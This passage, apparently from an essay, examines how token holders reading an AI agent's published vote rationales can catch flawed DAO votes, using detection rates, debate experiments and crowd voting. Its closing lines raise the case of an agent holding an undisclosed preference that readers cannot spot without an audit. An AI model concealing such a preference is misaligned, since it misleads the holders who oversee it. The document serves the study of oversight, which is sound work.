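These experiments mostly test ordinary people reading alone, with a few dollars at stake. But a DAO needs only one person to notice a bad vote, as long as that person tells the others and they listen. L2BEAT did roughly this when it challenged Event Horizon's mandate. Regular readers also learn an agent's habits, and some have enough money in the treasury to make it worth spending an evening checking its votes.

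Park's detection rates give a rough idea of how much extra readers help. If five people independently read each rationale, and each has a 39.4% chance of detecting a missing step, the chance that at least one of them notices is 92% (1 − 0.606⁵). But each also has a 15.5% chance of objecting to a sound rationale, so at least one of the five will object to 57% of the sound ones. If 5 of 100 rationales are flawed, about 59 will draw an objection, and fewer than 5 of those will be flawed.

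If the community waited until two readers objected, it would receive about 20 alerts, of which about 3 would be genuine. It could investigate that many, but it would miss about two of the five flawed rationales. Experienced readers should do better than Park's participants, who each saw one text. However, readers who follow the same forum may all miss the same omission, and then five readers would catch little more than one would.

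No known experiment has tested whether a few critics can alert other token holders to an AI system's bad vote. *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?* provides the closest evidence, from three survey experiments in which politicians' explanations stopped working once somebody else suggested an ulterior motive. Critics may therefore be able to counter even a well-written rationale. But suggestions from partisan sources with little credibility also weakened the explanations, so a rejected applicant could damage an AI system's honest rationale by claiming that the operator was biased.

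When a critic posts specific objections beside the rationale, other holders can read something like a debate, which improved people's judgement in Carro's experiments. Combining readers' opinions may help further, since accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups of people read a debate and their answers went into a weighted vote. Replacing the readers with language models is less promising. Debate made GPT-5.2 somewhat more accurate as a judge, but it did not help most of the models and may have made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate.

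Human readers are most useful when they know something the agent does not. For example, a token holder who has worked with an applicant may remember a project the applicant abandoned. The finding stated in the title of *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) is a reason to collect such knowledge before anyone reads the agent's rationale. A DAO could ask a few regular readers to post their own assessments, then publish the rationale.

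Readers can spot a misread budget or a rule the agent misapplied, and a handful of readers may be enough. But even excellent readers can find only what the record shows, so exposing an undisclosed preference would usually still take an audit.
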